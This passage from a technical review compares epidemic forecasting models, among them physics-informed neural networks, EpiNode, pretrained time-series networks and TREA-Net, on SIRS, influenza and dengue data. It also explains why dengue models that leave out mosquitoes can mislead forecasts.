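An equation loss solved the problem for SIR data but not for SIRS data. The reason may be that early data contain almost no information about how fast people lose immunity, even though that rate strongly affects the long-run forecast. Suppose R0 is 2 and people are infectious for five days on average. During early growth, about one person loses immunity for every 40 new infections if immunity lasts 100 days on average, and one for every 120 if it lasts 300 days. Nearly everyone is still susceptible at that stage, so neither rate of loss visibly affects the curve. In the long run, however, 2.4% of the population is infectious at any time in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

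The last failure involved a network that continuously adjusts to observed infections. It worked on simulated SIRS data with constant rates but missed the pattern of real influenza-like illness over several seasons. Su and colleagues attribute this to influences such as season and waning immunity, which the network had to infer from infections alone.

### How EpiNode works

Their own model, EpiNode, is meant to avoid these problems. It splits the past infection series into components that vary at different speeds and groups them into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. It then extends these into the forecast period by continuing the trend along a straight line fitted to its latest values, repeating the last seasonal cycle, and holding the remainder at its past average.

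Each component drives a separate neural ODE. Another network combines their outputs into rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss, which must stay within ranges chosen for the disease. A solver then uses these rates in the SIRS equations to compute the infectious share. Training adjusts the networks until the computed share matches the observed infections. Like universal differential equations, this method needs no equation loss.

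EpiNode therefore has an explicit rule for the future transmission rate, which time-varying models usually lack. But the rule is a form of statistical smoothing, so any success it has is partly due to smoothing.

### Forecasts with matching and mismatched equations

Su and colleagues tested EpiNode and competing methods on simulated SIR, SEIRS and SIRS epidemics, the last with either constant or periodic rates. They also used weekly data on influenza-like illness in ten US regions from mid-2022 to mid-2025. EpiNode's SIRS equations are too general for the SIR data, which have no waning immunity, and they lack the latent period in the SEIRS data.

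The competing models included two versions of the EINN, the network by Rodríguez and colleagues that combines a PINN with other data. One version uses SIRS equations, and the other keeps the original SEIRM equations, which have no waning immunity.

The table shows errors in the timing and height of the main peak. Negative values mean that the forecast peak was too early or too low. Standard deviations are in brackets and measure variation between training runs, not between outbreaks. ARIMA has none because it gives the same result every time. Timing is in time steps for simulated data and in weeks for influenza.

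| Data | Error in peak | EINN-SIRS | EINN-SEIRM | ARIMA | EpiNode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, constant rates | Timing | −56 (3.2) | 131 (63.1) | −125 | 0 (1.6) |
| | Height | 0.035 (0.013) | 0.144 (0.078) | −0.054 | −0.005 (<0.001) |
| SIRS, periodic rates | Timing | 1 (1.7) | 118 (43.6) | 147 | 2 (0.7) |
| | Height | −0.027 (0.011) | 0.072 (0.089) | 1.198 | −0.054 (0.008) |
| SIR | Timing | −1 (0.8) | 40 (14.5) | 13 | −1 (0.0) |
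| | Height | −0.067 (0.010) | −0.198 (0.068) | −0.006 | −0.059 (0.003) |
| SEIRS | Timing | −52 (49.3) | −30 (14.1) | 91 | −7 (9.5) |
| | Height | 0.033 (0.013) | 0.073 (0.063) | −0.014 | −0.001 (0.002) |
| Influenza-like illness | Timing | −14 (8.9) | 3 (12.9) | 28 | 0 (0.7) |
| | Height | −0.063 (0.009) | −0.018 (0.053) | −0.057 | −0.018 (0.003) |

The two EINNs share a design, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of the equations. The version with SIRS equations was more accurate on timing and height for both sets of SIRS data and for the SIR data, often by a wide margin. On the SEIRS data, where both versions have the wrong equations, it was more accurate on height but less accurate on timing. The choice of equations therefore seems to matter, at least when one of the options is close to the equations used to simulate the data.

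EINN-SIRS forecast poorly even with the right equations. On noise-free SIRS data with constant rates, it predicted the peak 56 steps too early, and its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.035, slightly worse than ARIMA's 0.032. A neural ODE without any epidemic equations missed the peak by only two steps on average, although its runs varied by about 12 steps. EINN-SIRS must have failed here because of its training or because infection data alone did not determine its hidden compartments.

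ARIMA's narrow win overstates how well it forecast the wave. Its highest forecast came 125 steps before the real peak and was too low, so it probably predicted hardly any wave. RMSE penalizes such forecasts lightly. A model that predicts the right wave at the wrong time adds error both where it misses the real wave and where it predicts one that doesn't occur. If the two waves don't overlap, its squared error is twice that of a model that predicts no wave.

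When the rates varied, ARIMA's RMSE was 0.82, compared with 0.025 for EINN-SIRS. This gap also exaggerates the value of the equations. ARIMA's forecast peak was too high by 1.198, where 1 is the whole population, so it predicted more infectious people than there were people. Capping the forecast at 100% or damping the trend would have prevented the worst of this error, and a sensible forecaster would do one or the other with or without a model of transmission.

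### EpiNode's success with imperfect equations

Su and colleagues report that EpiNode had the lowest RMSE on every dataset, including those that don't match its SIRS equations. But EINN-SIRS predicted the peak's height better than EpiNode on SIRS data with periodic rates, and ARIMA did on SIR data.

The SIRS core is an especially rough approximation for influenza. EpiNode starts with nobody immune, which was certainly untrue of influenza in the United States in mid-2022. It also treats the surveillance series as the infectious share of the population, although the series measures illness among people who see a doctor. EpiNode still placed the average peak in the right week.

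EpiNode can work with imperfect equations because its flexible rates can make up for a missing latent period or a wrong level of immunity. The forecast then depends on whether the rates continue sensibly, which EpiNode handles by extrapolating their trend and seasonal pattern. These results support using imperfect equations with rates that can change, but they don't show that a model with fixed SIRS equations would stay accurate under the same mismatch.

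In their ablations, Su and colleagues varied the number of components, how they were separated, the number of neural ODEs and the use of lagged values, but never removed the SIRS equations. Three components worked best on four of the five datasets, and separate neural ODEs beat a single one. These results support the decomposition. To find out what the equations add, one would have to forecast from the same trend and seasonal pattern without them.

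The benchmark also favored EpiNode. Su and colleagues tuned its decomposition and lags for each dataset but ran the baselines at their default settings. They also modified the EINNs, changing the equations in one version and the target from deaths to infections in the other. Every model received only the infection series, so the EINNs had none of the mobility, survey or search data they were designed to use. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence of how the original method would perform with its usual data and careful tuning.

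In the influenza test, Su and colleagues trained the models on the first 70% of the three years, including two winters, and forecast the remaining period of about 47 weeks, including the third winter. ARIMA and four of the neural models all put the peak exactly 28 weeks late, which suggests that their forecasts peaked only at the end of the window. The comparison also lacks a persistence baseline. It doesn't include a seasonal average of the two earlier winters either, which would have been a much harder benchmark.

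EINN-SEIRM missed the influenza peak by three weeks on average, but the standard deviation was 12.9 weeks, so a single training run could easily be three months off. EpiNode was far more consistent between runs, but its accuracy varied between regions. It underestimated sudden surges in the central states and the Pacific Northwest, where the latest winter looked less like the earlier ones. A model that repeats the last seasonal cycle would probably do poorly in those regions.

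For short-term influenza forecasts, biological detail may matter less than a good record of past seasons. In *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* (2026), training hybrid models on historical data improved accuracy by 22.4%, and adding emergency-department visits improved it by another 5.3%. Adding biological complexity brought little or no further gain, and the visit data partly made up for mechanisms missing from the equations. A simplified version ranked among the top performers in the 2025–26 FluSight challenge, in which teams forecast US influenza in real time. Forecasters in London in March 2020 had no earlier COVID-19 waves to learn from, so errors in the equations were much harder to offset.

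## Forecasting dengue, which mosquitoes transmit

The London equations left out how people responded to the epidemic, whereas SEIR equations for dengue leave out the route of infection. People catch the virus from *Aedes* mosquitoes and mosquitoes catch it from people, so equations for person-to-person transmission are wrong whatever constants they use. They can still produce nearly the right case counts under some conditions, and the full equations, which include mosquitoes, show what those conditions are.

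### The human and mosquito equations

Let S and I be the fractions of people who are susceptible and infectious, and let I_v be the fraction of mosquitoes that carry the virus. A simple model is

dS/dt = −b_h I_v S

dI/dt = b_h I_v S − γI

dI_v/dt = b_v I(1 − I_v) − μI_v

The rate b_h is how fast a susceptible person would catch dengue if every mosquito carried the virus, so it is proportional to the number of mosquitoes per person. The rate b_v is how fast an uninfected mosquito would catch the virus if everyone were infectious. Mosquitoes die at rate μ, and uninfected young ones replace them. *Some Models for Epidemics of Vector-Transmitted Diseases* (2016) likewise assumes that mosquitoes never recover, and includes their births and deaths because they live much shorter lives than people.

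If mosquito infections adjust quickly, dI_v/dt is close to zero, which gives

I_v = b_v I/(b_v I + μ).

Suppose mosquitoes live ten days on average (μ = 0.1) and b_v is 0.3 per day. When 1% of people are infectious, 2.9% of mosquitoes carry the virus. When 10% are infectious, 23% do. The simpler formula I_v = (b_v/μ)I gives 3% and 30%, so it is accurate as long as few people are infectious at once. Substituting it into the human equations gives

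dS/dt = −βSI, with β = b_h b_v/μ.

This is the SIR model, with the effect of the mosquitoes included in β. Its R0 is b_h b_v/(γμ), although some papers count the mosquito as a separate generation and report the square root.

The simpler formula overstates the infected share of mosquitoes when many people are infectious, so it can only overestimate the epidemic. Relatedly, Daley and Swift prove in *The Size of a Major Epidemic of a Vector-Borne Disease* that the final size of a vector-borne epidemic is never larger than that of an SIR epidemic with the same R0.

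### Where a human-only model fails

**Delays.** Mosquito infections take about 1/μ, or ten days, to catch up with a change in human infections. The virus also has to incubate in the mosquito for a time τ before the mosquito can pass it on. With both delays, a growth rate r implies

R0 = (1 + r/γ)(1 + r/μ)e^(rτ).

Cases growing at a rate of 0.03 per day double every 23 days. At this growth rate, with an infectious period of five days and an incubation period of ten days in the mosquito, the SIR formula, 1 + r/γ, gives an R0 of 1.15, while the full formula gives 2.02. With no prior immunity, the SIR model predicts that 25% of people will eventually catch dengue, while the model with mosquitoes predicts up to 80%.

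Supplying the correct R0 doesn't solve the problem. In an SIR model with an R0 of 2.02 and a five-day infectious period, cases grow at a rate of 0.20 per day and double every three and a half days. An SEIR model can match both dengue's growth rate and its R0, but only with a latent period of 25 days. A jointly fitted network that can adjust the latent period freely may therefore fit dengue counts well but return a value that is absurd for a human infection.

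**Mosquito numbers.** Because b_h depends on the number of mosquitoes per person, β rises and falls with the mosquito population. In a model with constant β, a dengue season can end only through a shortage of susceptible people, which is the same error as in the London models of the lockdown. A time-varying β can follow the season, but not every change in mosquito numbers. After spraying, for example, the mosquitoes that replace the dead ones hatch uninfected. They have to bite an infectious person and survive the incubation period before they can infect anyone, so transmission recovers later than mosquito numbers.

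**Temperature.** A mosquito can transmit dengue only if it survives the virus's incubation period, which happens with probability e^(−μτ), where μ is the mosquito's daily death rate and τ is the incubation period in days. *Modeling Dengue Transmission and Vaccination* (Pandey, 2014) gives an incubation period of eight to twelve days. With μ = 0.1, 45% of mosquitoes survive eight days and 30% survive twelve, so the shorter incubation increases transmission by half. Mosquito lifespan has an even larger effect. Shortening the average life from 10 days to 6.7 cuts transmission by 60% when incubation takes ten days, because fewer mosquitoes survive it and the survivors have less time left to bite.

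Temperature affects how often mosquitoes bite, how quickly the virus incubates inside them and how long they survive. *TREA-Net* (Shukla, Panja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work indicating that transmission peaks near 29°C and almost stops below about 18°C or above 34°C. Rain fills the containers where mosquitoes breed, but heavy rain can wash out the larvae.

Dengue has four serotypes. Infection with one gives lasting immunity to it and, at most, brief protection against the others. A city where 60% of people are immune to one serotype may have almost no immunity to another, so a single susceptible compartment, S, cannot describe the city's immunity, even in a model that includes mosquitoes.

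A human-only model is a fair approximation when one serotype dominates, few people are infectious at once, mosquito conditions are stable, and cases change little over the few weeks that the virus takes to pass through a mosquito. Slow changes in mosquito numbers cause smaller errors if the modeller keeps re-estimating the transmission rate β.

### Thai data with and without mosquitoes

Pandey, Mubayi and Medlock (2013), in *Comparing vector–host and SIR models for dengue transmission*, fitted both kinds of model to Thai case counts of dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe form of the disease. The SIR model, which does not represent mosquitoes explicitly, was "substantially better", and they concluded that models for some populations may not need to include them.

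Pandey's dissertation compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit but penalizes each estimated constant. A model with three extra constants has to make the data about 20 times as probable to match the simpler model's AIC score. Most mosquitoes live less than a month, so the monthly counts contain little information about the delays that distinguish the two models. The SIR model scored better because the mosquito equations didn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for their extra constants. This doesn't show that the SIR model would forecast better, particularly after a change in the weather.

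The fitted constants were also uncertain. Pandey's estimates of R0 for Thailand were between 1 and 3, while other studies found values as high as 10 to 12. When he varied R0 and refitted a simple dengue model, the best estimate of existing immunity also changed. Early growth can't be used to determine both values, because an R0 of 1.5 with nobody immune produces the same early growth as an R0 of 10 with 85% immune.

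Other researchers have defended leaving mosquitoes implicit. *Bifurcation analysis of a two-infection transmission model with explicit vector dynamics* (2026) concludes that this simplification can preserve important aspects of transmission. Steindorf, Stollenwerk and colleagues, in *Beyond the biting*, note that scarce data make models of both humans and mosquitoes hard to validate. *Estimating the basic reproduction number for single-strain dengue fever epidemics* uses a person-to-person SEIR model to keep the statistical computation manageable.

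### Human-only equations against exponential smoothing

Dengue forecasting studies test three things that are easy to confuse: whether wrong equations forecast better than smoothing, whether equations adapted to dengue do, and whether either forecasts better than a pretrained network. A result on one of these questions is little evidence about the others.

Dudley and colleagues provide the most direct test of wrong equations. They compared three methods for forecasting weekly dengue cases in Brazilian states one to four weeks ahead: a PINN with standard SEIR equations, exponential smoothing, and their simulation-grounded network (SGNN), which learns from simulated outbreaks. At every forecast date, they retrained the PINN and the exponential smoothing model on all available data. They trained the SGNN without dengue data, and they report that its simulations included only diseases that spread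 directly between people.

| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNN | 0.80 | 47% | 90% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.04 | 45% | 90% |
| PINN with SEIR equations | 2.03 | 31% | 64% |

The SGNN's error was 57% lower than the PINN's and 24% lower than the smoother's, so the PINN's error was about 1.8 times the smoother's. The smoother did slightly worse than persistence on WIS.

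The lack of mosquitoes in the equations is a doubtful explanation for the PINN's poor dengue forecasts, because in the same study its point forecasts were also poor for COVID-19, which people transmit to one another. Their error was 2.12 times that of persistence for COVID-19 and probably about 1.75 times for dengue, if exponential smoothing had the relative error of 0.99 that *Mantis* reports for the same Brazilian dataset. The PINN's WIS, however, was much worse for dengue than for COVID-19. Dudley and colleagues did not run the same PINN with mosquito equations, which would have shown how much of the error came from leaving mosquitoes out.

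They suggest that the SGNN succeeded because it had learned general features of epidemics, such as delays and the depletion of susceptible people. A simpler explanation is that its training simulations included seasonal cycles and abrupt changes in transmission. A model that leaves out mosquitoes but lets β change can often approximate one that includes them, especially over four weeks.

*Mantis* reports scores for the larger network that its developers built on the same principle, this time including simulations of mosquito-borne disease.

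| Model | Relative error | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.94 | 1.58 |
| Recurrent network | 1.34 | 1.62 |

Seasonal ARIMA had a slightly lower error than persistence but a much worse WIS. Its intervals were too wide, with 73% of observations inside the 50% intervals.

Mantis and the SGNN have the same WIS and coverage to two decimals for both dengue and COVID-19 deaths. Two networks with different training data would be unlikely to match so exactly, and the papers share several authors, so these are not two independent successes for simulation training. If the scores come from a single network, the network tested on dengue may have been trained on mosquito simulations after all.

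Mantis also mistimed the 2004 surge in the Brazilian state of Alagoas. Its eight-week forecast predicted the surge's height accurately but placed it 18 weeks too early. The developers attribute the error to the absence of covariates, meaning related disease series such as hospital admissions.

### Mosquito compartments inside the network

Adding mosquitoes to a PINN is straightforward, because each new compartment just adds another residual to the equation loss. It is harder to show that including mosquitoes improves forecasts, and the PINNs that include them have not been compared with a simple statistical baseline.

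Shaier and colleagues included dengue among their simulated tests. Their network trained for about 58 hours and recovered most of the rates to within 3%. But the range allowed for most rates was so narrow that guessing would have done nearly as well. For the rate at which people enter the population, the range was 1% either side of the true value, so a random guess would be off by 0.5% on average, and the network was off by 0.7%. Only the human recovery rate had a wide range, 50% either side, and its error was 10%. In the published equations, people's risk of infection is also constant, however many mosquitoes carry the virus, so the test did not include the feedback between mosquitoes and people.

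Harshit and Harjule, in *A Fractional Physics-Informed Neural Network with Ensemble Learning for Dengue Forecasting*, used real data, 936 weeks of cases from San Juan, Puerto Rico. Their equations have four compartments for people and two for mosquitoes, and separate networks estimate the two infection rates from environmental data. They also replace ordinary derivatives with fractional ones:

D^α f(t) = 1/Γ(1−α) × ∫ f′(u)/(t−u)^α du, from u = 0 to t,

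where Γ is the gamma function, which here only sets the scale. This is a weighted sum of all past slopes, with more weight on recent ones. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary derivative, and smaller values give the distant past more influence. The idea is to represent lasting effects of earlier conditions, which ordinary compartmental equations can carry forward only through the current state. Harshit and Harjule trained five networks with α between 0.8 and 1 and averaged their predictions.

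| Model | Mean absolute error, test weeks |
|---|---|
| Average of five networks | 6.25 |
| Best single network (α = 0.95) | 6.70 |
| Ordinary derivatives (α = 1) | 7.26 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 8.81 |
| Convolutional network | 9.80 |

Averaging was sensible because the validation data were not useful for choosing α. The network with α = 0.8 had the lowest validation error and the highest test error, 9.71. Two of the four fractional networks forecast the test weeks better than the ordinary network and two did worse, so the evidence that fractional derivatives improve forecasts is weak.

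The evidence for the mosquito equations is weaker still. Training reduces the weight on the equation loss by 5 to 7% at each pass through the data, so after 100 passes it is below 1% of its initial value. This protects the fit from errors in the equations, but it also means the equations have little influence by the end. There is no version without the equations for comparison. The rates are labeled "per week" but match the durations given beside them only if they are per day. As weekly rates, they would make people infectious for 3 to 20 weeks.

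Harshit and Harjule do not say how far ahead they forecast, and their inputs for each week include that week's environmental data, which a forecaster would have to predict. They also do not compare their results with a persistence or smoothing baseline. Their best R², the share of variance explained, is 0.90, but repeating last week's count would achieve the same if successive weekly counts have a correlation of 0.95.

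In the bioRxiv preprint *Inferring unobserved vector dynamics for dengue forecasting*, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a PINN to reconstruct the number of infected mosquitoes, which nobody had counted, by fitting cases reported in 15 countries between January 2014 and April 2025. A recurrent network then forecasts that number one month ahead from its past values and from the climate five months earlier. They feed the results back into the transmission equations to make projections of up to two years.

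This approach models climate as acting on the mosquitoes, as it does in reality. But the recurrent network is trained to predict an output of the assumed equations, so accurate predictions don't show that this output resembles the real mosquito population. When conditions are stable, those equations make infected mosquitoes roughly proportional to infectious people, so the reconstruction may largely repeat the case counts. The fit also covers the whole period, so cases reported later can influence the estimate for an earlier month. A fair test would reconstruct the mosquito population using only the data available at each forecast date, then compare the resulting case forecasts with a seasonal average.

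### Equations adapted to dengue against statistical forecasts

Older evidence gives little reason to expect biological detail to improve forecasts. Johansson and colleagues (2019) organised an open challenge in which 16 teams forecast the timing and height of the peak and the total number of cases over eight dengue seasons in San Juan and in Iquitos, Peru. Models that used biological mechanisms and data had lower skill on average. Skill was also low early in the season and lowest in the largest epidemics, when good forecasts would have been most useful. The teams differed in many ways besides their use of mechanism, so this is not a controlled comparison.

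One of the winning teams, Johnson, Gramacy and colleagues (2018), used Gaussian processes to match the current season to the paths of earlier ones, deliberately ignoring most of the biology. This generally did better than their own regression on weather and other data. *Revealing Dengue Dynamics Through a Novel Bin-Wise Gaussian Process Model* includes environmental and socioeconomic conditions in its Gaussian process, and associates high risk with heat, rain and poorer areas.

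Combining forecasts is safer than relying on any one of these models. Ensembles consistently beat individual models in the 2019 challenge. A 2025 study in PNAS found that no single dengue model was best across all places and forecast horizons, but its ensembles were reliably among the top three.

Newer results favour adapted equations. In *An explainable covariate compartmental model for predicting the spatio-temporal patterns of dengue*, an SEIR model combined with a network that uses climate data was more accurate in Sri Lanka than a deep network without compartments. This supports using compartments, but it doesn't show that they would outperform a smoother.

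Shukla and colleagues do compare an adapted PINN with a simple statistical model. Their equation, the environmental time-series SIR model (ETSIR), uses y = log(1 + cases) and predicts

y_t = [c₀ + c_I × (sum of recent y) + g_P(rain) + g_T(temperature)] × y_{t−1}.

g_P and g_T are piecewise linear and change slope at a threshold, so the effect of extra rain or heat can weaken or reverse. The sum of recent values is meant to capture the persistence of an outbreak and the loss of susceptible people. For future weeks, the model uses the average weather for the time of year.

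Despite its name, ETSIR is closer to an autoregression with weather effects than to the SIR equations, because it has no compartments and no population size. A small error in its constants can ruin the forecast. Suppose there are 54 cases, so y is about 4. If the bracket stays at 1.05, the forecast for eight weeks later is about 370 cases. If it stays at 1.10, the forecast is about 5,300.

Shukla and colleagues forecast dengue up to eight weeks ahead in 15 Malaysian and 22 Mexican states, after giving the models only 78 or 104 weeks of local data. One of the models, ETSIR-PINN, is a simple network with the ETSIR equation in its loss. The table shows the mean absolute error in weekly cases. The test period begins when the local data end, so the 78-week and 104-week columns cover different periods.

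| Model | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 75.7 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| ETSIR alone | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| ETSIR-PINN | 48.1 | 49.4 | 68.9 | 75.4 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 34.7 | 43.8 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| N-HiTS, a network trained on local data | 28.4 | 29.0 | 68.7 | 61.0 |
| TiRex, a pretrained network | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
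| TREA-Net with TiRex | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

The PINN's error is 22 to 41% lower than ARIMA's across the four settings. Most of that improvement probably comes from the network rather than the equation, because adding the ETSIR loss reduced the simple network's error by only 12% on average. If the reduction was similar in every setting, the network without the equation would still have had a lower error than ARIMA in all four. In Malaysia with 78 weeks of data, for example, its error would have been about 55, compared with ARIMA's 76.

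The equation made training much more consistent. With 78 weeks of data, it cut the standard deviation between training runs from 7.9 to 2.0 cases in Malaysia and from 14.2 to 0.4 in Mexico. This is good evidence that an imperfect equation can stabilise a network when data are scarce, even though this one forecasts very poorly by itself in Malaysia.

ARIMA may also have been a weak baseline. Its error in Malaysia is about three times that of TiRex. The table of results has no persistence baseline, which would forecast each count by repeating the last one. Shukla and colleagues calculated persistence errors to evaluate ETSIR in each state but did not report them alongside the other models, so we can't tell whether the PINN would have beaten persistence.

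### Pretrained networks

Shukla and colleagues applied TiRex, a time-series foundation model, without retraining, and it had a lower error than ARIMA, the PINN and every network trained on local data. The next table shows the Brazilian results beside those from Malaysia and Mexico. A ratio below 1 means the PINN did better.

| Question | PINN | Compared with | PINN's error ÷ the other model's |
|---|---|---|---|
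| Do wrong equations beat smoothing? | SEIR, Brazil | Exponential smoothing | 1.8 |
| Do adapted equations beat a statistical model? | ETSIR, Malaysia and Mexico | ARIMA | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Do wrong equations beat a pretrained network? | SEIR, Brazil | SGNN | 2.3 |
| Do adapted equations beat a pretrained network? | ETSIR, Malaysia and Mexico | TiRex | 1.3 to 2.0 |

Correcting the equations may explain the drop from 1.8 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the studies also differ in their countries, forecast horizons, networks and statistical models. Nobody has run one PINN on the same dengue data with both sets of equations. PINNs have lost more consistently to pretrained networks, namely the SGNN, which learned from simulated epidemics, and TiRex, which learned from time series in general. Only the SGNN's win can be credited partly to mechanistic models, because they generated its training data.

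### Using the equation as an input

Shukla and colleagues' main proposal, TREA-Net, keeps the ETSIR equation but removes it from the loss. It starts with a forecast from TiRex or another network and adds a correction:

final forecast = network's forecast + g × Δ.

Two small networks calculate a correction, Δ, and a gate, g, from the original TiRex forecast, the ETSIR forecast, and the absolute difference between them. Δ can be positive or negative, and g, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. Suppose TiRex forecasts 0.40 and ETSIR forecasts 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the highest count in the training data. If Δ is −0.10 and g is 0.6, the final forecast is 0.34. If g were near zero, the forecast would stay close to 0.40.

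TREA-Net trains its correction networks on 16 years of weekly data from Colombia and 19 years from Nicaragua, then keeps their weights fixed. For a new country, it estimates only two numbers, one that rescales every correction and one that shifts every forecast. The calculation treats each state and week separately, so it works for any number of states.

Unlike a PINN, TREA-Net can learn to give the equation less weight where the equation forecasts badly. With 78 weeks of data from Malaysia, ETSIR's error was 56 times that of TiRex, yet TREA-Net improved on TiRex by 5%. The improvement averaged 7.1% across the four settings, but it was 14.8% for Mexico with 104 weeks of data and only 4 to 5% in the other three.

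In an ablation with 104 weeks of data, removing the ETSIR input raised TREA-Net's error from 25.5 to 27.4 in Malaysia, which is worse than TiRex alone, and from 51.2 to 57.1 in Mexico. Without ETSIR, TREA-Net still kept about a third of its improvement over TiRex in Mexico. Learning the correction only from local data raised the error by 5% in Malaysia and barely changed it in Mexico.

But the ablation doesn't show that knowledge of transmission was responsible. ETSIR also supplies seasonal information, through average rainfall and temperature, and a second forecast based on local history. Shukla and colleagues did not try a regression on weather and recent cases, which might have been just as useful as an input.

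Shukla and colleagues examined whether the gate closes when ETSIR is unreliable. Across Malaysian states, the average gate value tended to be lower where ETSIR's error relative to persistence was higher (correlation −0.70). Across Mexican states, the correlation was 0.01. In Mexico, the gate instead varied between forecast dates, and its value correlated weakly with the forecast error (−0.27). Malaysia showed no such pattern. They conclude that the gate adapts to whichever kind of variation matters most in a country. This is plausible, but two countries with different patterns are not enough to establish it.

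TREA-Net improved forecasts in 18 of 20 combinations of network, country and length of history. Shukla and colleagues also report statistically significant improvements in nine of the ten pairings of network and country. Each test used five training runs for each length of history, all on the same outbreaks. The tests show that the gain is repeatable when the network is retrained, but not whether it would appear in another country or a later epidemic.

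Shukla and colleagues set the width of the forecast intervals from recent forecast errors, a method called conformal prediction. Eight weeks ahead in Mexico, TREA-Net's 90% intervals were 29.6% narrower than TiRex's, and both models' intervals covered about 87% of observations. One or two weeks ahead, TiRex's intervals were narrower. In Malaysia, both models' intervals covered only 81% of observations, because the errors used to set the width came mostly from quiet weeks and the test period included larger epidemics. The forecasts also use average weather for the time of year, which doesn't show whether a season will be unusually hot or wet, so Shukla and colleagues suggest using real weather forecasts instead.
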